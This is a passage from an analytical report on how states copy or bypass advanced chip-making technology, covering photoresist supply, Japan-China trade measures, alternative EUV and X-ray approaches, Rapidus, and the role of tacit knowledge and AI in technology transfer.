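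Beijing therefore looks unlikely to meet its goal of making 40% of the country's resist by 2026, except perhaps in the oldest types. China also imports most of the resins, photosensitive compounds and solvents that go into its resists, so resist made in China can still depend on foreign suppliers.

There are some signs of faster progress. Xuzhou B&C, a Chinese firm in which Huawei's investment arm put 300 million yuan in 2021, makes its own resins and photoacid generators. It has supplied JSR since 2012, so it can evidently make ingredients to a Japanese standard. Chinese fabs have also begun to adjust their processes to suit domestic resists, which they had no reason to do while Japanese resist was easy to buy. This could shorten qualification considerably, since the resist no longer has to match a Japanese product exactly.

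Fu Zhiwei, Xuzhou B&C's chairman, said in March 2026 that the company aimed to mass-produce its main advanced resists within five years. Nata's experience suggests that a 2031 target is optimistic for the finest ArF layers. EUV resist will take longer, because developers need an EUV scanner to test it and China has only a prototype.

### Has Japan restricted resist sales to China?

In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that Japan might intervene militarily if China attacked Taiwan. Rumours soon spread on Chinese social media that Canon, Nikon and other Japanese companies had stopped shipping photoresist, though Canon and Nikon don't make it. On 1 December a Korean newspaper reported that Japan had effectively halted shipments. Two days later the Japanese government's spokesperson denied it.

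The rumour spread again in the summer of 2026, this time with the names of four real resist makers. 虎嗅网 checked it against Chinese customs data, which show more than 8,900 tonnes of resist imports from Japan between January and May and no sudden drop in any month.

This rules out a general halt but not a narrower one. If it all cost $150 a kilogram, imports at that rate would be worth $3.2 billion a year, four times China's market for semiconductor resist. Most of the tonnage must therefore be cheaper material, probably for displays and circuit boards. Imports of ArF resist could stop without visibly changing the total, just as EUV resist was too small a part of South Korea's imports to show up in 2019.

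愛傳媒 repeats a Chinese social-media account's claim that Japan now reviews ArF and EUV resist sales case by case, with each review taking up to 90 days. The account also claims that new ArF orders have almost stopped. 中财网's *光刻胶国产替代加速 ArF验证突破引爆供应链重构* (2026) also reports the 90-day reviews. Neither the Japanese government nor the companies have confirmed any of this. A quiet slowdown is possible, but a ban is unlikely while China accounts for more than a quarter of world demand.

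Since 2024, Japan has required companies to report certain technology transfers to the government before they sign a contract, then wait 30 days or more. The list of covered technologies includes photoresist and grew again in August 2026, according to 观察者网's *日本新增5项对华出口管制，中国产业界这次还怕吗？* (2026). The rule makes it harder for Japanese firms to expand production in China as they did in South Korea after 2019.

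China has also restricted trade with Japan. In January 2026 it banned exports to Japan of goods with possible military uses. In September it began requiring deposits of up to 99.2% on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas that fabs use to deposit thin films. *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026) describes Japan as the leading producer of the ultrapure grade. The largest deposits almost double the price of the gas, so China presumably expects its fabs to be able to buy it from domestic or other foreign producers. China has not imposed similar deposits on Japanese ArF resist.

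### Where AI fits in

AI is well suited to finding resist recipes, because the task is to search thousands of possible mixtures for one that balances conflicting properties. In 2022, IBM researchers reported using AI models to propose new photoacid generators. Finding a new ingredient is only the first of the five stages of replication.

AI could shorten the search for a recipe considerably, but a latecomer would have less data to train it on. Japanese suppliers and their customers own the most useful data, which are the results of thousands of recipes on real production lines. A better search also would not have helped Nata much, because it had a recipe good enough to pass qualification in 2020 and was still selling very little of the resist four years later.

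## Different routes to advanced chips: new light sources, X-ray lithography and Japan's Rapidus

China's scanner, memory and resist makers are mostly trying to reproduce products that foreign suppliers already sell. A state could instead get the suppliers' help to catch up, or try a bypass, which does the same job with different physics. Two American start-ups, xLight and Substrate, are working on bypasses, as are Tsinghua University in Beijing and Canon in Japan, the only one of the four with a machine on sale. Japan's Rapidus has relied on foreign help since 2022, using ASML's scanners and a process from IBM.

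### xLight's accelerator

xLight wants to replace the exploding tin droplets in ASML's machines with a free-electron laser. An accelerator brings electrons almost to the speed of light and sends them through an undulator, a long row of magnets with alternating poles. The magnets make the electrons swing from side to side, and the swinging electrons give off light. This light pushes back on the electrons and sorts them into thin slices one wavelength apart. The slices then radiate in step, which makes the light stronger and sorts the electrons more tightly still.

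xLight's own staff explain the physics. Black, Nguyen and colleagues, in *FELs and the Future of Lithography*, give the wavelength as

λ = λᵤ / (2γ²) × (1 + K²/2)

where λᵤ is the distance over which the magnets repeat, γ is the electrons' energy as a multiple of their energy at rest, and K depends on the strength of the magnets. With magnets that repeat every 2 centimetres, a K of 1 and a γ of 1,054, the light comes out at 13.5 nanometres. Raising the electrons' energy by about 40% would halve the wavelength. A tin source can't do this, because the tin atoms fix the wavelength.

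The electrons lose very little of their energy in the undulator. xLight plans to send them back through the accelerator out of step with its field, so that they slow down and transfer most of their remaining energy to the next batch. Black and colleagues say that one such machine could deliver 2,000 watts to each of eight scanners on 4 megawatts of electricity, and that eight tin sources need 8.8 megawatts to deliver 500 watts each. That would make xLight's source about nine times as efficient. TrendForce's *Musk Signals Interest in FEL-EUV for Terafab* (2026) cites an estimate from the Chinese press that implies a factor of six.

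The design doesn't seem settled, as sources differ on the number of scanners per accelerator. Black and colleagues give 8, and Kelez's *Reviving Moore's Law with an EUV FEL* gives 10. xLight's *Utility-Scale Light For The Whole Fab* gives 12 in one place and 16 in another, and van Gerven's *XLight gets federal boost for EUV source* (2025) gives 20 or more.

No light from xLight's machine has reached a wafer. *Free-Electron Lasers for Large-Scale EUV Lithography* (Nguyen, 2026), presented at a physics conference in May 2026, contained only simulations and conceptual analyses. In June the US government signed a final award of $150 million for a prototype in Albany, New York, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* (2026). Dina (2026), in *xLight EUV bet*, reports that the company was also in talks to raise $350 million. xLight aims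 to connect the prototype to an ASML scanner and run wafers by 2028, according to Bits&Chips' *Ousted Intel CEO Gelsinger joins alternative EUV source technology developer*.

Reliability matters more when scanners share a light source. If twelve scanners have separate sources that are each down 5% of the time, the fab is missing less than one scanner on average. A single accelerator feeding all twelve, with the same downtime, would stop all EUV work for about 18 days a year. xLight (2024) lists full redundancy as a design feature, which presumably means duplicating the parts most likely to fail.

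ASML is also improving its own light source, which reached 1,000 watts in a proof of concept in February 2026. According to *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026), this means that source power will no longer limit output, which should eventually reach 400 to 500 wafers an hour. ASML had studied and rejected an earlier free-electron laser. *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech* (Shilov, 2026) reports that ASML gives xLight basic support but chose in September to stay with tin plasma.

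Even if xLight succeeded completely, ASML would keep its monopoly, because xLight's light has to go into an ASML scanner and reflect off Zeiss mirrors. xLight calls EUV lithography a chokepoint in *Building the world’s most powerful Free Electron Lasers*, but it presents its product as an improvement to ASML's machines. The United States would mainly gain an alternative to Trumpf's laser. Elon Musk has endorsed free-electron lasers for Terafab, a planned giant chip factory, but TrendForce points out that Terafab would probably still depend on ASML.

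### Tsinghua's storage ring

Tsinghua's design also uses electrons and an undulator, but it circulates the same electrons in a ring so that they give off light on every lap. The thin slices of electrons would blur because electrons with slightly different energies drift apart, so in steady-state microbunching a laser keeps re-forming the slices. Electrons in a slice radiate in step, so twice as many electrons give four times as much power.

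The physicists Daniel Ratner and Alexander Chao proposed steady-state microbunching (SSMB) in 2010, and Tsinghua set up a team to develop it in 2017. *Update of Tsinghua SSMB EUV Light Source Development* (Deng, 2022) gives a target of more than 1,000 watts per scanner, with several scanners on one ring. A first experiment, published in *Nature*, demonstrated the principle, though not with EUV light (Tsinghua University, *Microbunching illuminates new technological horizon*).

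Progress since then has been mostly theoretical. Deng, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Steady-State Micro-Bunching based on Transverse-Longitudinal Coupling*, compared three versions and preferred one that uses the beam's flatness, because it needs a less powerful laser. In September 2025 the team was still working on its proof-of-principle experiment, according to Pan (2025), in *Steady state microbunching high power light source*. In May 2026 Zhao and Pan presented an arrangement of magnets for the ring in *The lattice design for very high average power steady-state microbunching*. Sixteen years after the proposal, the project hasn't reached the first of the five stages of replication, a working component.

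The ring could solve the power problem that holds back China's other light sources, but it would not improve the mirrors, which are the weakest part of the Shenzhen prototype.

### Substrate's X-rays

X-ray lithography is older than EUV. Researchers at MIT made the first working devices with it in 1972, and IBM built chips with it in the 1990s. The industry lost interest because ordinary lithography kept improving, while X-rays needed huge accelerators and were very hard to focus. Substrate says it has a new machine that overcomes these problems. The machine uses an accelerator to make the X-rays, but the company hasn't disclosed their wavelength or how the optics work.

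Substrate came out of secrecy in October 2025 with performance figures and images of its patterns. Patel, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool*, compared these results with those of the best existing machines. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, has worked with Substrate since 2022, although they say the analysts who did the comparison had no access to confidential information.

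| Measure | Substrate's figure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch (width of a line plus the gap beside it) | 36 nm in the published image | About 28 nm for standard EUV, 20–22 nm needed for the newest chips |
| Overlay | 1.6 nm | About 0.9 nm on ASML's latest EUV machines |
| Variation in feature size across a wafer | 0.25 nm | 0.7 nm on an ASML machine |
| Cost of a finished wafer | 50% lower | 25% lower on SemiAnalysis's most favourable assumptions |

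The lines are only 12 nanometres wide, but width is a weaker test than the 36-nanometre pitch. Overexposing a line can make it thinner, while packing lines closely is harder. Patel and colleagues nonetheless put the machine in the same class as ASML's High NA scanners, because it printed line ends only 13 nanometres apart and dense contact holes in a single exposure. The figure for variation is almost too good, since it is smaller than a fab can normally measure. According to the job site Simplify, Substrate began claiming a 24-nanometre pitch in 2026, which would beat standard EUV.

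Light of a shorter wavelength delivers fewer photons at the same dose, which worsens the random variation that already affects EUV. The table shows how many photons land on a round contact 12 nanometres across at a dose of 20 millijoules per square centimetre.

| Wavelength | Photons per contact | Typical variation |
|---|---|---|
| 13.5 nm (EUV) | 1,540 | 2.6% |
| 6.5 nm | 740 | 3.7% |
| 2 nm | 230 | 6.6% |

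To match EUV's level of variation, a machine would need twice the dose at 6.5 nanometres and nearly seven times the dose at 2 nanometres, the shortest wavelength xLight hopes to reach. The dose would have to be higher still if the resist absorbs a smaller share of the X-rays. X-rays also knock loose electrons that travel through the resist and blur the pattern, and some X-rays pass through the resist and can damage the transistors underneath.

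Substrate plans to build its own fabs and compete with TSMC rather than sell its machine, which makes the task much larger. Its founder, James Proud, wants to produce the first processors by 2028. Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider®– Substrate X-Ray Lithography*, describes what the company has as "part of a process step among thousands". Hutcheson, who has followed EUV since 1988, had heard from industry experts that Substrate has something, but noted that the next opening for new lithography in production is 2030 and that early machines should already be shipping to fabs.

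Patel and colleagues reach a similar date, late 2029. This is their best case, in which Substrate takes two years to develop its process, customers take a year to design chips, and increasing production takes another year. SiliconANGLE (2025) calls Proud's three-year timeline unlikely, because TSMC spent decades and billions of dollars on its process, and Intel and Samsung haven't matched it. Substrate had raised $100 million at the time, 1.5% of what ASML had spent on EUV by 2017.

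### Canon's stamp

In nanoimprint lithography, a machine puts droplets of liquid resin on the wafer, presses a patterned template into them, hardens the resin with ordinary ultraviolet light and lifts the template off. The method needs no projection optics, and its resolution isn't set by the light source. Canon's product page for its machine, *FPA-1200NZ2C*, gives a minimum line width of 14 nanometres.

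Stamping is the most attractive of the four bypasses for a state that can't make EUV mirrors, but it has its own difficulties. A scanner shrinks the errors in its mask along with the pattern, but a stamp has to be as fine as the finished chip. The stamp also touches the wafer, so a particle stuck to it can leave the same flaw in every impression until someone notices. The machine makes about 11,000 impressions an hour, at roughly a hundred fields per wafer and 110 wafers an hour. The stamp must also line up with the layers below while pressing on a wafer that isn't perfectly flat.

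The Economist's *Race on to build complex machines producing AI chips* reports Canon's estimate that its approach costs about 40% less than a comparable ASML machine. But ASML's High NA scanners process over 180 wafers an hour, and if the 40% refers to the price of the machine, Canon's lower output cancels the saving almost exactly. Lower running costs might still favour Canon. It claims up to 90% lower power consumption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japan's DNP targets 2027 mass production of 1.4nm nanoimprint templates*.

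Canon launched its nanoimprint machine in October 2023 and shipped one to a chip consortium in Texas a year later (Canon, 2024). Nanoimprint has so far been more successful in products such as phone displays than in chips, though it is making some progress in memory, where a few defects do less harm than in processors. Kazunori Iwamoto, the head of Canon's optical division, expects chipmakers to use it alongside EUV machines, which would still print the finest details. A Chinese start-up says it can mass-produce optical chips by nanoimprint without ASML's machines. Liu (2026), in *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV*, notes doubts about the company's volumes and yields and about whether the method suits other kinds of chip.

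### Rapidus: catching up with help

Rapidus set out to make 2-nanometre chips in Japan, which had no recent experience making the most advanced processors. IBM supplied the transistor design and trained Rapidus engineers, and ASML sold it EUV scanners. The Japanese government had promised 330 billion yen by early 2024, compared with 7.3 billion from private investors such as Toyota and Sony, according to the Government of Japan (2024).

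The main dates so far are:

- **November 2022:** the development project begins, according to Design & Reuse.
- **April 2025:** the pilot line opens in Chitose, on the island of Hokkaido.
- **July 2025:** prototype 2-nanometre transistors reach the expected electrical performance.
- **February 2026:** Rapidus closes a funding round of 267.6 billion yen.
- **2027:** planned start of mass production.

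Rapidus has finished its factory building and installed the tools. Engineers are now running wafers to measure the transistors and collect the data that customers need to design chips, according to Futurum's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*. Rapidus hasn't published its yield, but it was probably still low when the first wafer appeared, according to heise online's *Chip manufacturer Rapidus presents its first 2-nanometer wafer*. In February 2026, Digitimes named yield and steady orders as the company's main challenges.

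Orders are uncertain too. Zuhair reports support from large American companies in *Japan’s Rapidus Secures ‘Major’ American Customers for Its 2nm Process*, but Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* counts about 60 potential customers, none of which has committed to buying in volume. By 2027, TSMC and Intel will have moved on to a newer generation, so Rapidus is offering speed rather than the newest technology. It processes wafers one at a time at every step, even where other fabs treat them in batches. This is slower and more expensive for some tools, but engineers can change the settings from one wafer to the next, so they should learn more from each.

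Rapidus had working transistors two years and eight months after the project started. If it meets its target, it will reach mass production four to five years after the start. This is quick, but Rapidus didn't have to invent a scanner, and xLight estimates that building and equipping any leading-edge fab takes three to five years. Most of Rapidus's schedule may therefore be construction rather than learning.

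Rapidus depends on ASML, so its case doesn't count as replication. It is also an imperfect test of willing help, because IBM sold its chip factories in 2015 and had made 2-nanometre chips only in the laboratory, which leaves Rapidus to work out how to make them at high yield. TSMC could have taught it more, but has no reason to. Still, four to five years is a useful minimum for a newcomer that has to build a fab and learn an advanced process. An established chipmaker with a working fab should need less time. A state that first had to develop its own scanner would need more, unless it built the fab and trained its staff on foreign machines in the meantime.

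### Copying or bypassing

A state copying an EUV scanner starts with a proven design and with masks, resists, inspection tools and design software made for 13.5-nanometre light. Harry Levinson, a lithography consultant, told Semiconductor Engineering that the other equipment an EUV line needs, such as mask inspection tools, adds greatly to the financial risk. A state using X-rays or nanoimprint would have to change much of this equipment, without the twenty years of fault-finding that went into EUV.

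How much a bypass avoids varies a great deal:

| Route | What it avoids | What it still needs | Furthest public result |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLight | Tin plasma and Trumpf's laser | ASML's scanner, Zeiss's mirrors | Simulations, prototype planned for 2028 |
| Tsinghua | The same | EUV mirrors and the rest of a scanner | Experiment without EUV light |
| Substrate | ASML's scanners | A complete process, suitable masks and resists | Patterns on wafers |
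| Canon | Projection optics and an EUV source | Near-perfect templates, low defects | Machine delivered to a consortium |
| Rapidus | Inventing the tools and transistor | ASML's continued supply | Working transistors |

Copying therefore looks safer, and a bypass looks better only where the copier can't make a part it needs. China can't make the mirrors, which favours nanoimprint, or possibly X-rays, over a new EUV source. The United States doesn't have this problem as long as Zeiss keeps supplying ASML, so its bypasses are mainly insurance.

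A rich state can pay for several of these routes at once. If five independent projects each had a 10% chance of working within ten years, the chance that at least one would work would be 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). The true figure would be lower because actual projects share some problems, including resists and random defects.

In the early stages, AI should help a team developing a new design more than a team copying an existing one. Physicists know the equations for electron beams and X-ray optics well, so an AI system can try thousands of designs in simulation before anyone builds one. According to Simplify, in April 2026 AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving algorithms, cut Substrate's computing costs by 97% and sped up its simulations by 680%. A team copying a Zeiss mirror has less use for a design search, because its main difficulty is polishing the mirror.

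Nobody has decades of production data on a new method, so an outsider starts on equal terms with the incumbents. The lack of data becomes a drawback later, in the fab, because advanced lithography has well over 1,000 settings and measurements to watch. The AI systems that fabs use to control it learn from thousands of wafers, which ASML's customers have and Substrate doesn't.

Rapidus and the software company Cadence aim to halve chip design time with an AI agent. If Substrate's customers did the same, their year of design in Substrate's four-year best case would shrink to about six months, and the total to about three and a half years. Any larger saving would have to come from the other three years, when engineers run wafers through a real fab.

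## Tacit knowledge and how it passes between firms

Engineers who run wafers through a fab learn many things that never get written in a manual. This tacit knowledge is a common explanation for why a rival with full drawings, or even a machine to take apart, still can't make a good copy. In the cases that historians and sociologists have followed closely, lacking it delayed copiers by months or years but seldom stopped a determined state.

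### Three places where know-how sits

The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in mid-20th-century Britain, remarking that "we can know more than we can tell". According to Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Polanyi had a political purpose. He reasoned that if scientific skill was too personal for any government to possess, governments should leave the running of science to scientists.

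Later writers broadened the term. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, whom Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes, define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The brackets hide a large difference. For anyone trying to copy a chip-making tool, it helps to separate three cases:

- Some know-how is merely unwritten. An engineer could explain it, but nobody asked, or it seemed too obvious or too valuable to share.
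- Some is in the hands and senses, like the ability to ride a bicycle. People who have it can't describe it well enough for a beginner to succeed from the description.
- Some is spread across an organisation and its suppliers. An ASML engineer may know exactly how good a mirror must be and have no idea how Zeiss polishes it.

A patient interviewer can get some unwritten know-how onto paper, but manual skill usually takes practice beside someone who has it. Know-how spread across many companies is the hardest to move, because any one hire brings only a small piece of it. Harry Collins, the sociologist who did most to make Polanyi's idea researchable, emphasizes this shared form. In a review of a later book by Collins, Taber describes its claim that an important part of tacit knowledge belongs to a society rather than to any individual.

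### The laser that nobody could build from the journals

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser, which worked at atmospheric pressure. It was cheap and fairly simple. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the basic version could make another in a few days.

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) tracked down seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and later interviewed the five North American laboratories they had learned from. Nobody in the study had succeeded using written sources alone, even with access to unpublished reports. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Of the 12 links through which the knowledge passed, four involved someone moving for a long period. Both attempts to learn from a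 go-between who had all the details but had never built a laser failed.

Secrecy was part of the reason. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory admitted that a published article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some laboratories welcomed visitors and answered their questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask learned little.

In more interesting cases, the experts were unaware of some of what they knew. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives the example of a wire between two parts of the laser. The circuit diagram was correct but didn't show that the wire's length mattered. People who had seen a working model mounted a heavy component high up, close to the part it fed, while people working from the diagram put it on the bench, which made the wire too long for the laser to work.

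Experts could also be wrong about which details were important. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow this advice found it impossible and lost perhaps six months. Another British group had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape by hand, and an American group had built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

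Collins acknowledges that the case suits the argument unusually well, because the field was new and nobody had learned the necessary skills as a student. The barrier also fell quickly. By the time the study appeared, two or three companies were selling TEA lasers, and one journal article gave scale drawings and part numbers. Dennis describes the same change in a standard method for copying DNA, which at first worked only for technicians with "golden hands" and is now carried out by a machine that laboratories buy. Most chipmakers also get difficult know-how by buying tools that have it built in. A state under export controls can't do this, and neither can anyone trying to replace the toolmaker.

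Some of these barriers take a long time to overcome. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2000) reports that Western laboratories took twenty years to repeat a Russian measurement of how well sapphire vibrates, partly because they lacked the tacit knowledge needed to do it.

### Copying a bomb from a description

Nuclear weapons are a test with much higher stakes, since the states that copied them spared no expense. MacKenzie and Spinardi studied their spread and interviewed nearly fifty current and former weapons-laboratory staff. A chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* reports the results, with approximate dates for each programme.

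| Programme | Start | First test | Years | Help with the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None to copy |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed description from a spy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Staff who had worked on the American bomb |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No known contact with earlier designers |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Little, though Soviet experts trained engineers in related fields |

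Both the Soviet Union and Britain set out to copy the American atomic bomb, and both took longer than the Americans took to invent it. The leader of the Soviet design team said the stolen description hardly reduced the number of experiments the team had to do. The British could list the bomb's parts clearly from memory but often didn't know how to make them. Britain initially planned for fewer than 400 staff in its whole atomic research establishment. By 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers, and more than 1,000 of them worked on the weapon.

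These dates reflect more than tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union had to create a nuclear industry in a country wrecked by the war, and Britain's programme struggled to get skilled staff released from other government work. MacKenzie and Spinardi also report evidence against their own argument. In the foreign programmes known by the mid-1990s, the first tests all seem to have succeeded, even where the designers had no contact with anyone who had built a bomb. Livermore, America's second weapons laboratory, had access to all the documents of the first, yet its first two tests failed. But Livermore had deliberately tried something new, so its failures are as much evidence of the risks of a novel design as of missing skills.

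Dennis reasonably concludes that a programme without tacit knowledge will fail more often early on, cost more and take longer, but will probably not stop. This may be slightly too optimistic for chip-making, because a state needs only a few bombs that each work once, while a scanner has to print at least a hundred wafers an hour, almost without error, for years.

### Have complex machines become harder to imitate?

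Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that weapons have become harder to imitate over the past century. They say weapons have become more complex and their production more specialised, which outweighs the help imitators get from globalisation and the internet. They compare the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War with China's attempts to match American stealth fighters. Germany had its own version of HMS Dreadnought, the battleship that made earlier ones obsolete, about three years after the original entered service. China has had far more trouble with stealth, despite extensive cyber espionage.

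Gilli and Gilli dispute the "advantage of backwardness", the theory that latecomers catch up easily because they can use discoveries the leaders have already paid for. A follower in EUV does have this advantage, but mainly in the early stages. In a War on the Rocks essay, Gilli and Gilli quote the former American defence secretary Ashton Carter and co-authors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

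Robert Farley, a professor who writes on military technology, raised two objections that also apply to chips. The first, which Gilli and Gilli discuss in The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), is that China may trail the United States in stealth but is ahead of everyone else. An imitator can fail to match the leader and still get most of what it wanted. The second, which appears in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), is that export controls and intellectual property law also slow imitation, so complexity doesn't explain all of the delay. Governments would have little need for export controls if tacit knowledge were a sufficient barrier.

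China has been slow to make mirrors for EUV lithography, but it has also been unable to buy them or the best machines for making and measuring them. Nobody can say how much of the delay comes from missing know-how rather than missing equipment.

### What chipmakers learn from their own output and from others'

Economists have measured the effect of experience on chip costs without defining tacit knowledge. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) used quarterly shipments from 32 memory makers between 1974 and 1992, covering seven generations of DRAM, and found that costs fell by about 20% each time a firm's accumulated experience doubled. Most of the reduction came from higher yield. As many as 90% of the chips could be faulty early in a product's life, and fewer than 10% later.

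A firm's experience in this model includes some of what its competitors have learned. If all competitors count equally, it comes to roughly

experience = own output + 0.3 × everyone else's output

so a firm learned about three times as much from making a chip as from a rival making one. It made little difference whether the rival was in the same country. But the rest of the industry together usually produced more than three times as much as any one firm, so most firms owed more of their total experience to others than to themselves.

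This matters a great deal for a country that is cut off. Suppose the industry has made 100 million chips of some type, of which an established firm made 30 million and a newcomer made 2 million.

| Firm | Experience, in millions of chips | Cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Established firm | 30 + 0.3 × 70 = 51 | 1.0 |
| Newcomer in contact with the industry | 2 + 0.3 × 98 = 31 | 1.2 |
| Newcomer learning only from itself | 2 | 2.8 |

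A newcomer in normal contact with the industry is only slightly disadvantaged by being late. One that learns nothing from others has costs almost three times as high as the established firm's, and would have to make 25 times as many chips as it has so far to catch up. Even under an embargo, engineers read papers and change jobs, so a real firm would fall somewhere between these two cases.

The estimates have weaknesses. Irwin and Klenow had no cost data and had to infer costs from prices, and the chips they studied were far simpler than today's. They also could not identify how the knowledge passed between firms. It could have spread through engineers changing jobs, joint ventures or friendly conversations.

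In *Industrial policy in the global semiconductor sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) think knowledge crosses borders through technology transfers and through the chip designers and suppliers that deal with many factories at once. They stress that companies pass it on deliberately and can withhold it. A toolmaker's field engineer who has seen the same fault in ten fabs can fix it quickly in the eleventh. American restrictions on servicing advanced Chinese fabs remove this kind of help.

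Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of memory chips helped noticeably with the next in only two of seven cases. They also found that seven new firms entered the market for 64-kilobit chips without having made the previous generation. These results are encouraging for latecomers, because they show that a newcomer to chips can start with a new product instead of working through every earlier one. However, those entrants could buy tools from the established toolmakers, which a firm trying to replace those toolmakers cannot rely on.

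### Copying a factory when its owner wants to help

Know-how is hard to move even within a single company. Intel deals with this through a policy called Copy Exactly. Engineers perfect a new process in one fab, then reproduce everything that might affect the result in the new fab, including tool models, settings, chemical suppliers and plumbing details. Staff from the new fab train at the old one first. Intel doesn't need to know which details matter, because it copies them all. The same policy would have helped the British laser builders, who would have copied the short wire without anyone having to explain why it needed to be short.

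IBM shared knowledge between its plants with less uniformity. Its engineers, quoted by Irwin and Klenow, said they regularly compared the causes of faulty 64-kilobit chips at plants in Vermont and Germany, and that a breakthrough at one soon reached the other. This required measurements detailed enough to compare, and staff at both plants who had every reason to be honest. TSMC's plant in Arizona is a more recent example. Many observers expected it to fail because chip-making depends so much on experience, but Goldberg (2024) notes that it was reportedly on track to meet its production targets for 2025.

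China can't use Copy Exactly to replace foreign tools. Once a fab swaps an ASML scanner for a domestic one, it no longer has an exact copy, and its engineers have to find out again which settings work.

### What recruits and stolen files carried with them

Carter's point about theft leaves out hiring. Employees can take unwritten know-how with them when another firm hires them, and several well-documented cases suggest how much of it transfers this way.

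Software passes between firms most easily. Source code is completely written down and runs the same way on any suitable computer, so whoever has it needs little else to use it. In 2018 a California jury found that XTAL, a start-up founded by former employees of an ASML subsidiary, had stolen trade secrets, including source code for software that adjusts mask patterns so that they print correctly. The court later ordered XTAL to pay $845 million.

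Production recipes are harder to use. In December 2025 South Korean prosecutors charged ten people over the transfer of Samsung's memory technology to CXMT. They allege that one engineer copied hundreds of process steps by hand before leaving in 2016, and that CXMT also hired experienced Samsung staff. They say CXMT began mass production of that class of memory in 2023. CXMT spent some of those seven years building a fab and buying tools, but a company with the recipe and people who had used it still needed a long time to make the recipe work.

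Fujian Jinhua, another Chinese memory project, stalled before reaching volume production, after the US government stopped American companies from supplying it in October 2018 and the toolmakers' engineers left. Its Taiwanese partner UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing trade secrets from the American company Micron, while an American court acquitted Jinhua itself in 2024. The case shows that a stolen recipe is of little use without the suppliers. It doesn't show that the engineers' knowledge was what Jinhua missed most, because Jinhua lost spare parts and new tools at the same time.

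China's recruitment of former ASML staff is the most important case. Reuters' sources said the Shenzhen prototype would have been nearly impossible without them, so the recruits clearly brought something that documents could not. They probably knew which approaches ASML had tried and abandoned, how the subsystems fit together, and how a machine behaves when it is working properly. One of the leading Chinese teams publishing on light sources also works under ASML's former head of light-source technology.

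The mirrors lag behind, as one would expect if know-how stays with the people who use it. The recruits Reuters described came from ASML, which buys its mirrors from Zeiss. They could specify a mirror well and test a finished one, but most had presumably never polished one. Hiring a few dozen Zeiss opticians would help, though Zeiss also depends on its machines and suppliers.

These cases are a biased sample, because courts see only the thefts that somebody noticed, and companies that fail to use what they took rarely make the news. The Korean case has also not yet established how much of CXMT's success came from Samsung. Still, the cases together suggest that hiring the right people can get a follower to a working machine years sooner, but helps much less with later stages, which depend on many companies at once.

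### Can a language model teach a manual skill?

AI systems are trained on far more manuals and papers than any engineer has read. The TEA laser study suggests this might not help much with replication, since its participants had also read the papers and could not build a working laser from them alone.

The best direct test so far comes from biology. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of laboratory tasks. Half could get help from language models, and the other half had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (about 5%) completed the core sequence, compared with five (7%) in the internet-only group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, with the largest gap on a task completed by 69% of the AI group and 55% of the other group, but none of the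 differences was statistically significant. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. It also used models from mid-2025, and current ones are much stronger. Novices may be the wrong people to study anyway. Like the visitors who got truthful answers only to the questions they asked, a beginner often can't tell a chatbot what is going wrong. A lithography engineer with ten years' experience could describe the fault precisely and judge whether the advice made sense.

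The evidence that AI helps beginners is clearer in office work. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant trained on past conversations. Workers with the assistant solved about 15% more problems per hour, and the gains went mostly to the less experienced. The assistant seems to have passed on unwritten habits of the best workers. But it could learn these habits from transcripts, which contain nearly everything a support worker does, while a film of someone polishing a mirror leaves out the pressure, the heat and the feel of the tool.

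### Writing down what engineers know

Companies could give AI systems more to work with by recording their engineers' knowledge. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who work at Meta and two American universities, argue in *Academia x Industry* for doing this in chip design. Design teams rely on what the paper calls tribal knowledge, such as why a certain timing rule has an exception or which workaround suits a certain process. An AI agent can't see it and may break unstated rules. Lee and colleagues want companies to turn this knowledge into machine-readable specifications and constraints. They warn that if nobody records a piece of knowledge before its owner leaves, later improvements in AI won't recover it.

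Tacit knowledge can be recreated by experiment. Soviet bomb designers recreated a great deal of it this way, and an AI system that can run experiments could do the same. However, recreating the knowledge may take as long as developing it did the first time.

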